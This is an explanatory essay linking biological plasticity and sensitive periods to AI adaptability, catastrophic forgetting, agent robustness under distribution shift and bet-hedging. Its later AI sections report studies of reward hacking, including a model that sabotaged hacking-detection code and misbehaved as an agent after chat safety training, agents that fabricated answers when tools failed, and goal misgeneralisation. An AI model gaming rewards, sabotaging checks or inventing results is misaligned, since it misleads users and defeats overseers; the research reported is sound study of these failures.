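Suppose each extra unit of resources lets an animal raise three more offspring but also makes it one unit more plastic, which reduces its offspring by one. Animals will then have two more offspring for each extra unit of plasticity, and a researcher who couldn't measure resources would conclude that plasticity was beneficial. In this model, the usual method detects a cost of plasticity only if that cost is larger than the benefit of the extra resources.

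The model shows that real costs could go undetected, but not that they exist. It also applies only to comparisons between individuals or genotypes that differ in condition. The bacterial experiment compared how fast an ability disappeared with how fast mutation would be expected to remove it, so differences in condition don't easily explain the result.

A third approach is to simulate organisms that face only one kind of cost. Miras (2024), in *Exploring the costs of phenotypic plasticity for evolvable digital organisms*, simulated the evolution of modular robots. Each robot lived for 60 seconds and had to travel in one direction for the first 30 seconds and another for the rest. A signal indicated which way to go, and in the plastic populations it could also change how a robot's genes built its body or brain. Energy was unlimited and the signal was always right, so only genetic costs remained.

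Plastic robots did far better than fixed ones when the two directions were right and left, because a fixed robot that moves right must fail at moving left. The two kinds did equally well when the directions were right and down. A fixed robot can then compromise by moving diagonally, but it covers only 71 per cent as much ground in each direction as a robot that travels straight there at the same speed. Plastic robots should therefore have had an advantage of up to 41 per cent, but something cancelled it. Miras suggests genetic costs but cautions that another effect of plasticity might be responsible. Evolving two good ways of moving may also take longer than evolving one, although the plastic robots had stopped improving by the last 50 generations.

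The clearest costs involve learning. Besides the larvae that survived poorly, *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* (Frankenhuis and Walasek, 2019) cites flies that evolved shorter lives when researchers bred them to learn better. Murren and colleagues expect the costs of plasticity to be negligible in most organisms but considerable in those with large brains or sophisticated immune systems.

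### When an organism should stop listening

Costs alone don't explain why plasticity so often declines with age. A sensitive period is a stage of life when a given experience shapes an organism more than it would at other stages. If plasticity falls to zero afterwards, biologists call the stage a critical period. Models of sensitive periods treat development as a series of decisions made under uncertainty.

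Fawcett and Frankenhuis describe an influential model by Frankenhuis and Panchanathan in which the environment is either safe or dangerous and stays that way throughout development. At each step, the organism can either sample a cue or build one more piece of a phenotype suited to safety or danger, so every extra cue leaves less time for building. Its fitness depends on how well its final phenotype matches the environment.

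The organism updates its estimate by Bayes's rule, which gives the best possible use of the evidence. Let *q* be the chance that a cue is right, and suppose safety and danger are equally likely at the start. After *n* more danger cues than safety cues, the odds of danger are

(*q*/(1 − *q*))ⁿ to 1.

The table shows the estimated chance of danger when each cue is right 75 per cent of the time, so each danger cue triples the odds of danger and each safety cue divides them by three.

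| Sequence of cues | After 1 cue | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, danger, danger, danger | 75% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Danger, safety, danger, safety | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The first cue moves the estimate by 25 percentage points. If the cues agree, the fourth moves it by only about two points, but if they conflict, every cue moves it by 25.

Sampling another cue can improve an organism's fitness only if the cue could change what the organism builds. Suppose it can sample at most ten cues, and the first six all indicate danger. Even if the last four all indicated safety, danger would still be 90 per cent likely. More sampling can't change the decision, so the organism should start building at once. If the first six cues are evenly split, the decision depends on the remaining four, and the organism should keep sampling as long as enough time remains to build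 something useful.

Plasticity ends earlier when cues are reliable, because the organism needs fewer of them to become confident. To be 95 per cent confident, it needs the cues for one environment to outnumber the cues for the other by one if cues are right 95 per cent of the time, by three if they are right 75 per cent of the time, and by fifteen if they are right 55 per cent of the time. Members of the same species can also lose plasticity at different ages, because some happen to get more consistent cues than others.

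Panchanathan and Frankenhuis later modeled development without the conflict between sampling cues and building a phenotype, so that organisms received cues throughout development. Plasticity still declined, and faster when cues were more reliable. Once an organism is confident about its environment, further cues are of little use, even if sampling them doesn't interfere with building.

Some experiments suggest that plasticity lasts until the animal has gathered the information it needs. Rats raised in continuous white noise, which drowns out informative sounds, specialise their hearing well after the normal period. Young zebra finches with no adult to learn from can learn songs for longer than usual. But deprivation can also damage the brain, so a longer sensitive period doesn't prove that the brain is working normally.

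### Worlds that keep changing

These models assume that the environment stays the same throughout development. If it can change, new evidence becomes valuable again as old evidence loses value. *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* models organisms that develop over ten steps while their surroundings switch between two states. Whenever plasticity was worth having, it lasted until the end of development. If the environment changed often, plasticity was highest near the end, because the latest cues best predicted adult conditions.

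Organisms with short adulthoods relied heavily on the latest cues. When adulthood was long and one state was more common overall, it was better to prepare for that state, because the organism would be in it most of the time whatever the last cue had indicated.

In this model, staying plastic carried no fitness penalty, which favours plasticity. If the penalty were large enough, an organism might do better to stop being plastic early and accept some mismatch. The conclusion that critical periods don't evolve in changing environments therefore depends partly on how large the penalty is in real organisms.

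Cues can also become more reliable with age. An adolescent can learn much more than a child can about how hard it will be to find a partner as an adult. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021), in *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods*, let the reliability of cues vary during development to find out when sensitive periods should come later in life.

Fire salamanders show that an animal can correct an early mistake if it is still developing. In northern Israel, their larvae live in pools that may dry up. In *Compensatory Development and Costs of Plasticity*, Sadeh, Truskanov and colleagues (2011) gave some larvae water containing the powdered remains of dried-out larvae, an early sign that a pool is prone to drying. They then either lowered the water level or kept it constant, so the early cue was sometimes false. Each of the four combinations had eight tubs, with two siblings per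 tub.

The larvae that received the cue grew faster at first, and by day 22 they were 13 per cent larger. But larvae left the water at an average age of about 80 days when the water level fell and 92 days when it didn't, and the early cue made no significant difference to that age. The larvae had corrected for the cue almost completely, much as the leptin injections described earlier corrected the development of some rat pups.

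Catching up may be harmful, since patterns of mortality suggested that faster development is more dangerous. They also suggested that compensating for a false alarm and compensating for a missed warning aren't equally harmful. Sadeh and colleagues propose that the danger of developing faster could explain why sensitive periods close. The later an animal changes course, the faster it has to develop to reach its target in time, and at some point it does better to live with a mismatch.

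### Four costs of adaptable AI systems

Adaptability in AI has at least four drawbacks, which people often treat as one even though they affect different groups and have different remedies. Adapting through the prompt takes extra computation, and the model can be misled by what it reads. If a model instead adapts through further training, it can forget old skills, and its developers have to test it again.

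Computation is the easiest burden to calculate. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) considered typical language tasks in which a question and its possible answers took up 103 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Teaching the task through the prompt meant adding 41 worked examples of about 98 tokens each, so the model had to process 4,121 tokens instead of 103, or 40 times as many, for every question. Developers can avoid much of this work by storing the results for examples they reuse, but this takes up memory. These are burdens of using in-context learning. When Ku and colleagues suggested that in-context learning may be very little burden for a transformer, they were referring to keeping the ability.

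Networks forget because new training changes the weights that hold old skills. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three Scenarios for Continual Learning*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. When they then tested it on all ten digits, it was right about 20 per cent of the time, as it would be if it recognised only the last two. A network that trained on all ten digits together scored about 98 per cent. Mixing examples of old digits into the new training prevented most of the loss. An animal that learns a new song doesn't usually lose all its old ones, so nothing on DeWitt and colleagues' list quite matches this kind of forgetting.

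A model misled by its prompt is like a brood parasite that learns from the wrong species. In the previous section's test of outdated guidance, GPT-5.5 gave up about nine in ten of its correct medical answers. A model that ignored its prompt would have kept those answers, but it would also have ignored correct documents.

Updating a system means more testing for the people responsible for it, even when the update is an improvement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent, partly because the June version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. Users who had tested the model in March and relied on the result in June would have badly overestimated its accuracy on this task.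 These versions are long out of date, but any model that changes after testing raises the same problem.

### Networks that trained on blurred images

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn. The best-known early evidence came from an experiment modelled on cataracts. A child born with a cataract may never see well with that eye if surgeons remove the cataract too late. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) tested whether artificial networks have a similar critical period.

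They trained networks to classify small photographs of ten kinds of object. To imitate a cataract, they blurred the images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After a certain number of epochs (passes through all the training images), they switched to sharp images and trained for 160 more epochs, so every network ended with the same amount of training on sharp images.

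Networks first trained on blurred images recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, they never caught up with networks trained only on sharp images, and in the worst case their final error was three times as high. When the blur lasted just 40 epochs, it did the most harm if it began at around epoch 30 and little or no harm if it came late in training.

Networks that started with other faults, such as upside-down images or shuffled labels, soon recovered with no lasting effect. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, although noise contains no information about the objects. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred images learns something false, that pictures have no fine detail, whereas a network trained on noise learns nothing about pictures. Similarly, rearing animals in complete darkness can lengthen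 the critical period and lead to milder effects.

To find out what changed inside the networks, they measured Fisher information, which indicates how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. They summarised it as

tr(*F*) = E‖∇_w log *p*_w(*y*|*x*)‖²,

the average squared size of the change in the log-probability of an answer *y* to an image *x* when the weights *w* change slightly. It rose quickly early in training and then fell, even as accuracy continued to improve. Networks were most sensitive to blur at about the time it peaked. After that, the network could no longer shift work between its layers. One that trained on blurred images for too long kept relying on its upper layers, which process the overall shape of an image, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped.

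### A smaller loss than it first seemed

Later work suggests the damage is much less permanent. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment and found the same pattern. In the original design, the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, fell by 3 per cent every epoch. After 100 epochs of blurred images, it was therefore below 5 per cent of its starting value when training switched to sharp ones. When Pawlak reset the rate to its starting value at that point, the gap almost closed.

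Achille and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the learning rate fixed. They still found a critical period, and concluded that the falling rate couldn't be the cause. But their fixed rate was 0.001, one fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate. Their test ruled out a falling rate as the only cause, but not a rate that was too low throughout. Pawlak found that the higher the restarted rate, the better the network recovered, and that restarting at 0.001 could widen the gap.

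Pawlak also tested warm-starting, the common practice of training a model on the data available and continuing when more arrive. A network first trained on only 1,000 images, 2 per cent of the full set, ended up less accurate than one that had all the images from the start. The images were sharp, so the lower accuracy came from training too long on too few of them. Resetting the learning rate eliminated the gap.

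Resetting the learning rate is only a partial remedy. When Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes during early training, the network kept confusing those classes with others, and the reset helped less. Overall accuracy stayed high, so a developer could easily miss the problem. Larger steps also change the whole network, which may be undesirable if only one part needs correcting.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) examines why early training can trap a network at all. It found critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse exactly, and traced them mainly to the number of layers and the structure of the data. This is compatible with Pawlak's result, since depth and data may create the trap while the learning rate determines whether the network can get out. Many training methods bring little benefit after the critical period ends, so *One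 Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a way to detect that period during training. It reports cutting training time by up to 59.67 per cent with a negligible drop in accuracy.

### Losing the ability to learn new tasks

A network can also lose plasticity when nothing is wrong with its data. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, keeping the weights from one task to the next. Each task was to distinguish a new pair of photograph categories, such as two species of animal.

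The researchers measured accuracy only on the current task, so they weren't testing how well the network remembered earlier ones. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. The later tasks were no harder, but the network had become worse at learning, as some of its units stopped responding to any input and its weights grew steadily larger.

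Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the loss with a method called continual backpropagation. At each step, it gives new random weights to a very small fraction of the units that contribute least, so some parts of the network are always as they would be at the start of training.

Language models can have a related problem after very long pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two stages of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, one after training on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other after 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the model with more pretraining scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests.

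The extra pretraining made the model's abilities more fragile, so changes to the weights during fine-tuning did more damage, even though the model was no worse before fine-tuning. Random changes to the weights also did more damage the longer the model had trained. OLMo-1B is a very small model trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, so we can't tell from this result at what point, if any, a much larger model would have the same problem.

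These three losses have different causes. In the networks first trained on blurred images, the learning rate had fallen too low to undo what they had first learned. Dohare and colleagues' networks had too few working units left to learn with. OLMo-1B could still learn from fine-tuning, but it lost more of what it had already learned. Raising the learning rate helps the networks trained on blurred images, but it would probably make OLMo-1B lose even more.

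### Side effect or strategy

Natural selection could favour an organism that stops adapting at the right time. In models of sensitive periods, ending the period early leaves more time to build a phenotype, and the best time to end it depends on how reliable and consistent the cues are. White noise delays closure in rats, which suggests that the timing responds to information. Frankenhuis and Walasek note that molecular brakes on plasticity in the brain, such as the protein nets that form around some nerve cells, take energy to maintain. Animals would be unlikely to spend energy on these brakes if closure were just wear and tear.

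No comparable process determined when Dohare and colleagues' networks would stop learning. Training rewarded accuracy on the current task, but units that stopped responding reduced accuracy on later tasks. A small change to the algorithm restored the networks' plasticity and improved their performance.

The learning rate is a less clear case, because developers have a sensible reason to lower it. Smaller steps make a network less plastic, but they also let it settle on a good solution instead of jumping around it. However, the schedule in the blurred-image experiments cut the rate by 3 per cent every epoch, even after the images changed. A salamander larva's development, by contrast, sped up or slowed down with the water in its pool.

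The contrast has exceptions in biology too. The bacteria that lost the ability to form spores mostly lost it through mutation, with no sign that losing it helped them. Achille and colleagues also suggest that the brain may prune its connections because it has already lost the ability to reorganise information, rather than the other way round. If so, some critical periods in animals may begin as side effects of learning, as they do in networks, even if natural selection has since adjusted when they close.

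## How do AI agents fare when their work differs from their training tasks?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a search engine or a company's database. The model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. The model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so it keeps the patterns it learned from its training tasks even when the tasks change.

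Much of AI agents' training takes place in simulated workplaces, where a program can run a task thousands of times and score every attempt. A benchmark that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran shows how the scoring can work. Agents carry out tasks in eight areas of business, including human resources and customer service, and the grading program checks only whether the databases end up in the right state.

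In reinforcement learning, such scores serve as rewards. The model attempts each task several times, and the training program changes the model's weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked examples. With either method, the agent's behaviour can come to depend on anything that holds in every training task. For example, the tools may always have the same names and work at the first attempt, or every question may have an answer. An agent gains nothing in training by checking such things, because the result is always the same.

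### Changing one thing at a time

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when these regularities fail. They trained two copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places in Beijing using twelve database tools. One tool gave a place's name from its phone number and another gave its coordinates from its name, so finding the coordinates for a phone number took two steps. One copy learned from worked examples and the other through reinforcement learning.

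They then changed the wording of requests, the available tools, the feedback from tools, or the whole domain. The table shows the percentage of 880 test questions that each copy answered correctly at the end of its training. Where the researchers changed one tool at a time, the figure is an average over three tools.

| What changed | Trained on worked examples | Trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
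| Nothing | 82 | 91 |
| Request: irrelevant chat around the question | 75 | 61 |
| Tools: random codes instead of names | 65 | 86 |
| Tools: a familiar name with a new purpose | 50 | 69 |
| Tools: reversed order of use | 40 | 44 |
| Feedback: a tool returns nothing | 55 | 63 |
| Feedback: a tool names its replacement | 57 | 89 |
| Domain: medical facilities instead of places | 59 | 88 |

The copy trained on worked examples depended heavily on familiar names and often ignored what its tools returned. Its examples came only from successful runs, so it had never had to change course in response to a tool's output. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism more generally. Agents trained under idealised conditions learn to rely on immediate success, but real tools time out or return only part of an answer. The copy trained by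 reinforcement had received error messages after its own mistakes, which probably explains why it lost only two points when a tool's output named the tool that had replaced it.

Reinforcement learning didn't make the agent more robust in every respect, though. When irrelevant chat surrounded the question, the copy trained with reinforcement learning lost 30 points, while the other copy lost only seven.

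Reversing the order of the tools hurt both copies badly. In training they had to go from a name to coordinates and then to a phone number, and in the test they had to go the other way. The instructions stated the new order, but both copies often followed the old one. After 400 training steps, the copy trained on worked examples got only 13 per cent of these questions right, while the original model, without this training, got 20 per cent. The training had done harm, as an outdated response to midges does to a flea. By 800 steps the copy's score had risen to 40 per cent, for reasons that remain unclear.

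That comparison with the original model matters because a fall in the score doesn't by itself show that training did harm. Lv and colleagues argue that robustness declines as training continues, and the gap between familiar and changed conditions did often widen. For example, when a familiar tool had a new purpose, the gap for the reinforcement copy grew from 6 points early in training to 23 at the end. But its accuracy under the changed conditions also rose, from 48 to 69 per cent, so the later version was still the better one to use after the change.

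### When there is no answer

Every training question had an answer. To test whether the agents had come to rely on this, the researchers disabled a tool that had no substitute, so the right response was to say the question couldn't be answered. The original model did so 12.2 per cent of the time, and the copy trained on worked examples did so 0.2 per cent of the time. In one case, that copy received a message that the distance tool was unavailable but still reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres.

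The reinforcement copy usually acknowledged the failure, but often made up an answer anyway. Its reward shows why. Lv and colleagues calculated it as

reward = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format,

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and format measures whether the reply has the required layout. Suppose a guess in the right layout has a probability *p* of being correct. It earns 0.8*p* + 0.2 on average, while a refusal in the right layout earns 0.2. As long as every question has an answer, guessing never earns less than refusing, however small *p* is.

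The gap in the data seems to be the whole explanation for the copy trained on worked examples. When the researchers added examples of impossible tasks to its training, it recognised 99.2 per cent of the impossible tasks in the test. That rate doesn't measure whether the agent also began to give up on questions it could answer, which would make the result less impressive.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the database was artificial. To test whether the simulated tools caused the failures, the researchers replaced the distance tool with a live service that calculates driving distances and retrained both copies. They found the same patterns, which makes that explanation less likely, though they replaced only one tool.

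Larger models can also choose the right action but get a detail wrong because of what was normal in training. Liu and colleagues summarise a test in which users made requests in different languages but the tools accepted only English values. GPT-5's error rate was 13.5 per cent for English requests and 28.5 per cent for Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models typically understood the request and picked the right tool, but copied a Chinese word into a field that needed an English one. Poor knowledge of the language doesn't fully explain this, because all five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, even though Igbo is much rarer in training data.

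### Eleven years in charge of a company's money

Conditions can also change during a long task. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, put eleven language models in charge of the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. The company started with $15 million. Each month an agent could look up information and then take one action: close the books to get accurate accounts, ask for a loan or investment, or do nothing. Requests for funding could fail, and the money took one to six months to arrive. If cash fell below zero, the run ended with a score of zero.

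The economy followed the real record from 2015 to 2025, with the dates disguised. Conditions were good at first and then worsened, and most failures came between months 40 and 60. Five of the eleven models failed in every run. Han and colleagues report an overall survival rate of 16 per cent, although their figures for the individual models average 19 per cent.

Two finance professionals played the same simulation, and both survived. They built up cash quickly in the first 20 months, to a peak of more than $150 million, and this carried them through the bad years. Nine of the eleven models averaged peak cash of only $39 million to $56 million. The professionals closed the books in 94 per cent of months and asked for funding in only about 3 per cent, but they asked early and usually succeeded.

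The human result may overstate the players' skill. Two experts with the same lengths of experience as the players had checked the simulator's full trajectory for realism. If those experts were the players, they may have known that a downturn was coming.

Han and colleagues published detailed logs of two failures. In one, GPT-5.4 kept relying on a one-year forecast long after the year was over. In its first month, the agent noted that new lending was draining the company's cash, but it forecast that cash would double to about $31 million and concluded that it didn't need funding. The forecast was right about the direction, and cash reached $40 million in month 24. Cash then fell to $1.9 million in month 34 and recovered to $15 million, but the agent still raised nothing. In month 58 it described cash of $6.3 million as healthy, but that was the previous month's figure, and only $0.55 million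 was left. The company ran out of money a month later.

Qwen3.5-397B forecast 25 times between months 1 and 17 but never closed the books, so it kept testing its plan against its own assumptions while the company's loans shrank. It first asked for funding in month 33, with $261,000 left.

Qwen's forecasts were wrong, but neither company needed a correct forecast of the downturn to survive. When new money can take six months to arrive, even a manager who can't predict the economy has reason to hold a reserve and check it every month. These two failures look mainly like poor planning and monitoring, though the other runs may have failed differently.

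The simulation also can't show how much harm the change in conditions did, because Han and colleagues didn't run the same agents in an economy that stayed favourable. Some might have failed there too. The simulation erased the agents' conversation history every month, leaving them only their own notes, so the memory system may have caused part of the problem. Qwen's 9-billion-parameter model survived four runs in five, while its 397-billion-parameter model survived only one in five. This result drew much attention, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.21). All eleven models are older than today's best.

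### Skill aimed at the wrong goal

When a task changes, an agent may lose the competence to do it, or it may remain skilful but pursue the wrong goal. The standard example of the second failure is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past monsters and lava and is rewarded only for collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere.

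The agents generally ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. The researchers counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin but reached the end. "Goal" here is shorthand for what the agent's behaviour reliably brings about. In training, collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward on every level, so the scores couldn't distinguish an agent that did one from an agent that did the other.

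Even a test in changed conditions can miss the problem if it records only successes. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. That rate is weak evidence that the agent was searching for coins, since a baseline agent reached 55.50 per cent. A player crossing a level often runs into the coin by accident. The trained agent also kept moving to the right, past coins it hadn't touched. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same behaviour, which disappeared when the coin's position varied in training.

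Both kinds of failure appear among the Beijing agents. When the tools had to be used in reverse order, the agents lost competence and no longer knew how to reach the answer. The reinforcement copy's invented distances are closer to the wrong-goal failure in CoinRun. The copy could tell that the tool had failed but still produced what training had rewarded, a complete answer in the right layout. The distinction matters for safety because an agent that has lost competence tends to get stuck, while one with the wrong goal can do more damage the more capable it is.

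### How reward hacking spread

A wrong goal can also come from a faulty reward. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that exits before the tests have run, in a way that the grader records as a pass.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the wider effects of reward hacking in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where those methods would work. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried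 to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

They then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. The safety training helped much more in conditions like its own than elsewhere, which is the kind of matching effect that the four-cell test looks for.

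When the training prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. They think it works because a model learns to act like a rule-breaker in general when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. The behaviour that carries over into deployment therefore depends on both what training rewarded and how the training prompt framed it.

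A low rate of misbehaviour in tests doesn't prove that the problem has gone, because the tests may lack whatever triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this sort of misalignment, so that it reappears only when a prompt contains certain features.

The cheating itself is closer to developmental constraint than to mismatch, because the reward would be faulty even if deployment matched the training tasks exactly.

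### What year is it?

A simpler case is a model's assumption about the date. A model's training data end at a cutoff, and its weights contain no record of how much time has passed since. In a documented example from November 2025, Gemini 3 treated the end of its data as the present and generated replies denying that the year was 2025.

Suppose a company releases a model nine months after its cutoff, and people use it evenly over the following year. The true date is then between 9 and 21 months after the cutoff. A model that assumes no time has passed will be wrong in every conversation, by 15 months on average. If it added 15 months to its cutoff, it would never be wrong by more than six months. To do this, the model must know its cutoff, which is difficult because people keep writing about an event for years. The last months before the cutoff are therefore thinly covered and can seem more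 recent than they should.

Getting the date wrong matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. An agent that searches for this year's tax rates using last year's date will find the wrong rates, even if its search tool works perfectly. Developers can usually prevent the error by putting the current date in the prompt.

### Benchmarks and real work

Agents often do much better on benchmarks than in their actual work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*: many benchmarks measure progress against earlier models rather than against people, they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

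The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The top models scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November 2026, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on this work GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2.

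So the index doesn't capture something that matters at Epoch, though that isn't necessarily distribution shift. The work may be harder than the benchmarks, or the graders stricter, and outsiders don't know which tasks resemble each model's training. To isolate the effect of a shift, researchers would need equally difficult tasks, graded the same way, only some of which resemble the training.

A comparison by Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, comes somewhat closer to measuring how agents fare on work that differs from their training tasks. Mercor tested models on GDPval, a public benchmark of professional tasks, and on its own unpublished extension of the benchmark. The five leading models scored 13 to 27 points lower on the extension.

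| Model | Public benchmark | Unpublished extension |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 went from last on the public tasks to first on the new ones. If the new tasks were only harder, the models would probably have stayed in roughly the same order. The other four may have learned habits that particularly suit the public tasks. But their public scores are too close together for their order to mean much, so the evidence for this is largely Fable 5's change in rank. Mercor also stands to gain commercially if people doubt public benchmarks.

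Whatever its cause, the gap is narrowing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test that uses real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, and counts an agent's work as a success only if human judges find it at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test first appeared, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent.

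### When deployment changes the world

In the lending simulation, the economy followed the same path whatever the agents did. Real systems can change the conditions they were trained for, so even a perfect match between training and the world at launch may not last. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Performative Prediction*.

Imagine a navigation app that forecasts the delay on a main road. Without the app the delay is 30 minutes, but each minute of forecast delay persuades enough drivers to go another way to shorten the real delay by half a minute. If the forecast is *x*, the real delay is

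30 − 0.5*x*.

A model trained on data from before the launch forecasts a 30-minute delay, but the real delay is 15 minutes. Retrained on that result, it forecasts 15, and the delay rises to 22.5. A forecast of 22.5 then produces a delay of 18.75, and with further retraining the forecast and the delay both settle at 20 minutes. Retraining works here because drivers' response to each forecast minute removes only half a minute of delay. If it removed more than a minute, the forecasts would move further from the real delay with every round.

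Chatbots have measurably changed one source of their own training data. Much of language models' programming ability comes from training on sites like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For a baseline, it used similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then worse at mathematics.

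Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to these other sites. Experienced users cut back about as much as new ones, and the quality of posts didn't change significantly, so the missing posts weren't just beginners' questions. The study didn't measure whether later models became worse at programming, and AI developers have since found other sources of data, including code that models write and test themselves. But when a programming language changes, public answers from people who have used the new version are one of the main ways models learn about it, and the success of earlier models has made those answers scarcer.

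## What helps when the deployment world cannot be foreseen?

Developers cannot train a model for conditions that nobody can predict, but they can limit the harm when their expectations turn out wrong. Four ways of doing this have rough counterparts in biology.

| Response | In biology | In engineering | Works best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt during use | Learning and reversible plasticity | Looking up current information, or updating weights as answers arrive | Reliable information about the new conditions comes quickly |
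| Build a generalist | One phenotype that does tolerably well in all conditions | Training on deliberately varied conditions | Developers know the range of conditions but not which will occur |
| Spread the risk | Offspring of several kinds | Several different models | The kinds fail in different conditions |
| Retrain | A new generation develops in the new conditions | Training on newer data | The world changes slowly compared with the time retraining takes |

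Biologists count both the generalist and the mixed offspring as bet-hedging, which means accepting a lower average return in exchange for fewer disasters.

### Why a lower average can win

Suppose good and bad years are equally common and come at random. A specialist plant's population doubles in a good year and shrinks to 0.4 times its size in a bad one, while a generalist's multiplies by 1.1 in both. The specialist has the higher arithmetic mean growth factor, (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2, but one good and one bad year leave it with 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of its original population. Its long-run growth factor is the geometric mean, √0.8 ≈ 0.89 a year, so it declines while the generalist grows by 10 per cent a year.

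After five good years and five bad ones, 1,000 specialists would have become 328, and 1,000 generalists would have become 2,594. The average over all possible ten-year sequences is still higher for the specialists, at about 6,200, because a few sequences with many good years produce very large numbers. But specialists outnumber generalists only if at least seven of the ten years are good, which happens just 17 per cent of the time.

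A second specialist could double in exactly the years that are bad for the first. A plant whose seeds are half of each kind would then multiply by 1.2 every year, which beats the generalist. This works only because the two kinds do badly in different years.

Bet-hedging matters here because a bad year hits every plant at once. If good and bad conditions were instead scattered among many fields in the same year, a specialist with seeds in all of them would multiply by a factor of about 1.2 every year, and the arithmetic mean would be the right measure of its long-term growth.

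### When an AI developer's losses compound

The plain average is the right measure for a model that translates thousands of unrelated documents, because a bad translation today doesn't reduce the number of documents the model can translate tomorrow.

Losses compound when the result of one period limits what is possible in the next. A trading system that loses 60 per cent of its money has 40 per cent left to invest. In the previous section's lending simulation, running out of cash ended the run, so no later good year could make up for the loss.

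It also matters whether failures happen at the same time. A company might cope with a model that fails 1 per cent of its customers every day, but not with one that fails all of them on one day in a hundred, even though the average failure rate is the same.

### Why copies spread no risk

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to fail in the same unfamiliar conditions. Suppose five models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, but a vote among five identical copies would still be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Voting can remove some errors caused by random variation in the copies' answers, but not an error that all the copies learned in training.

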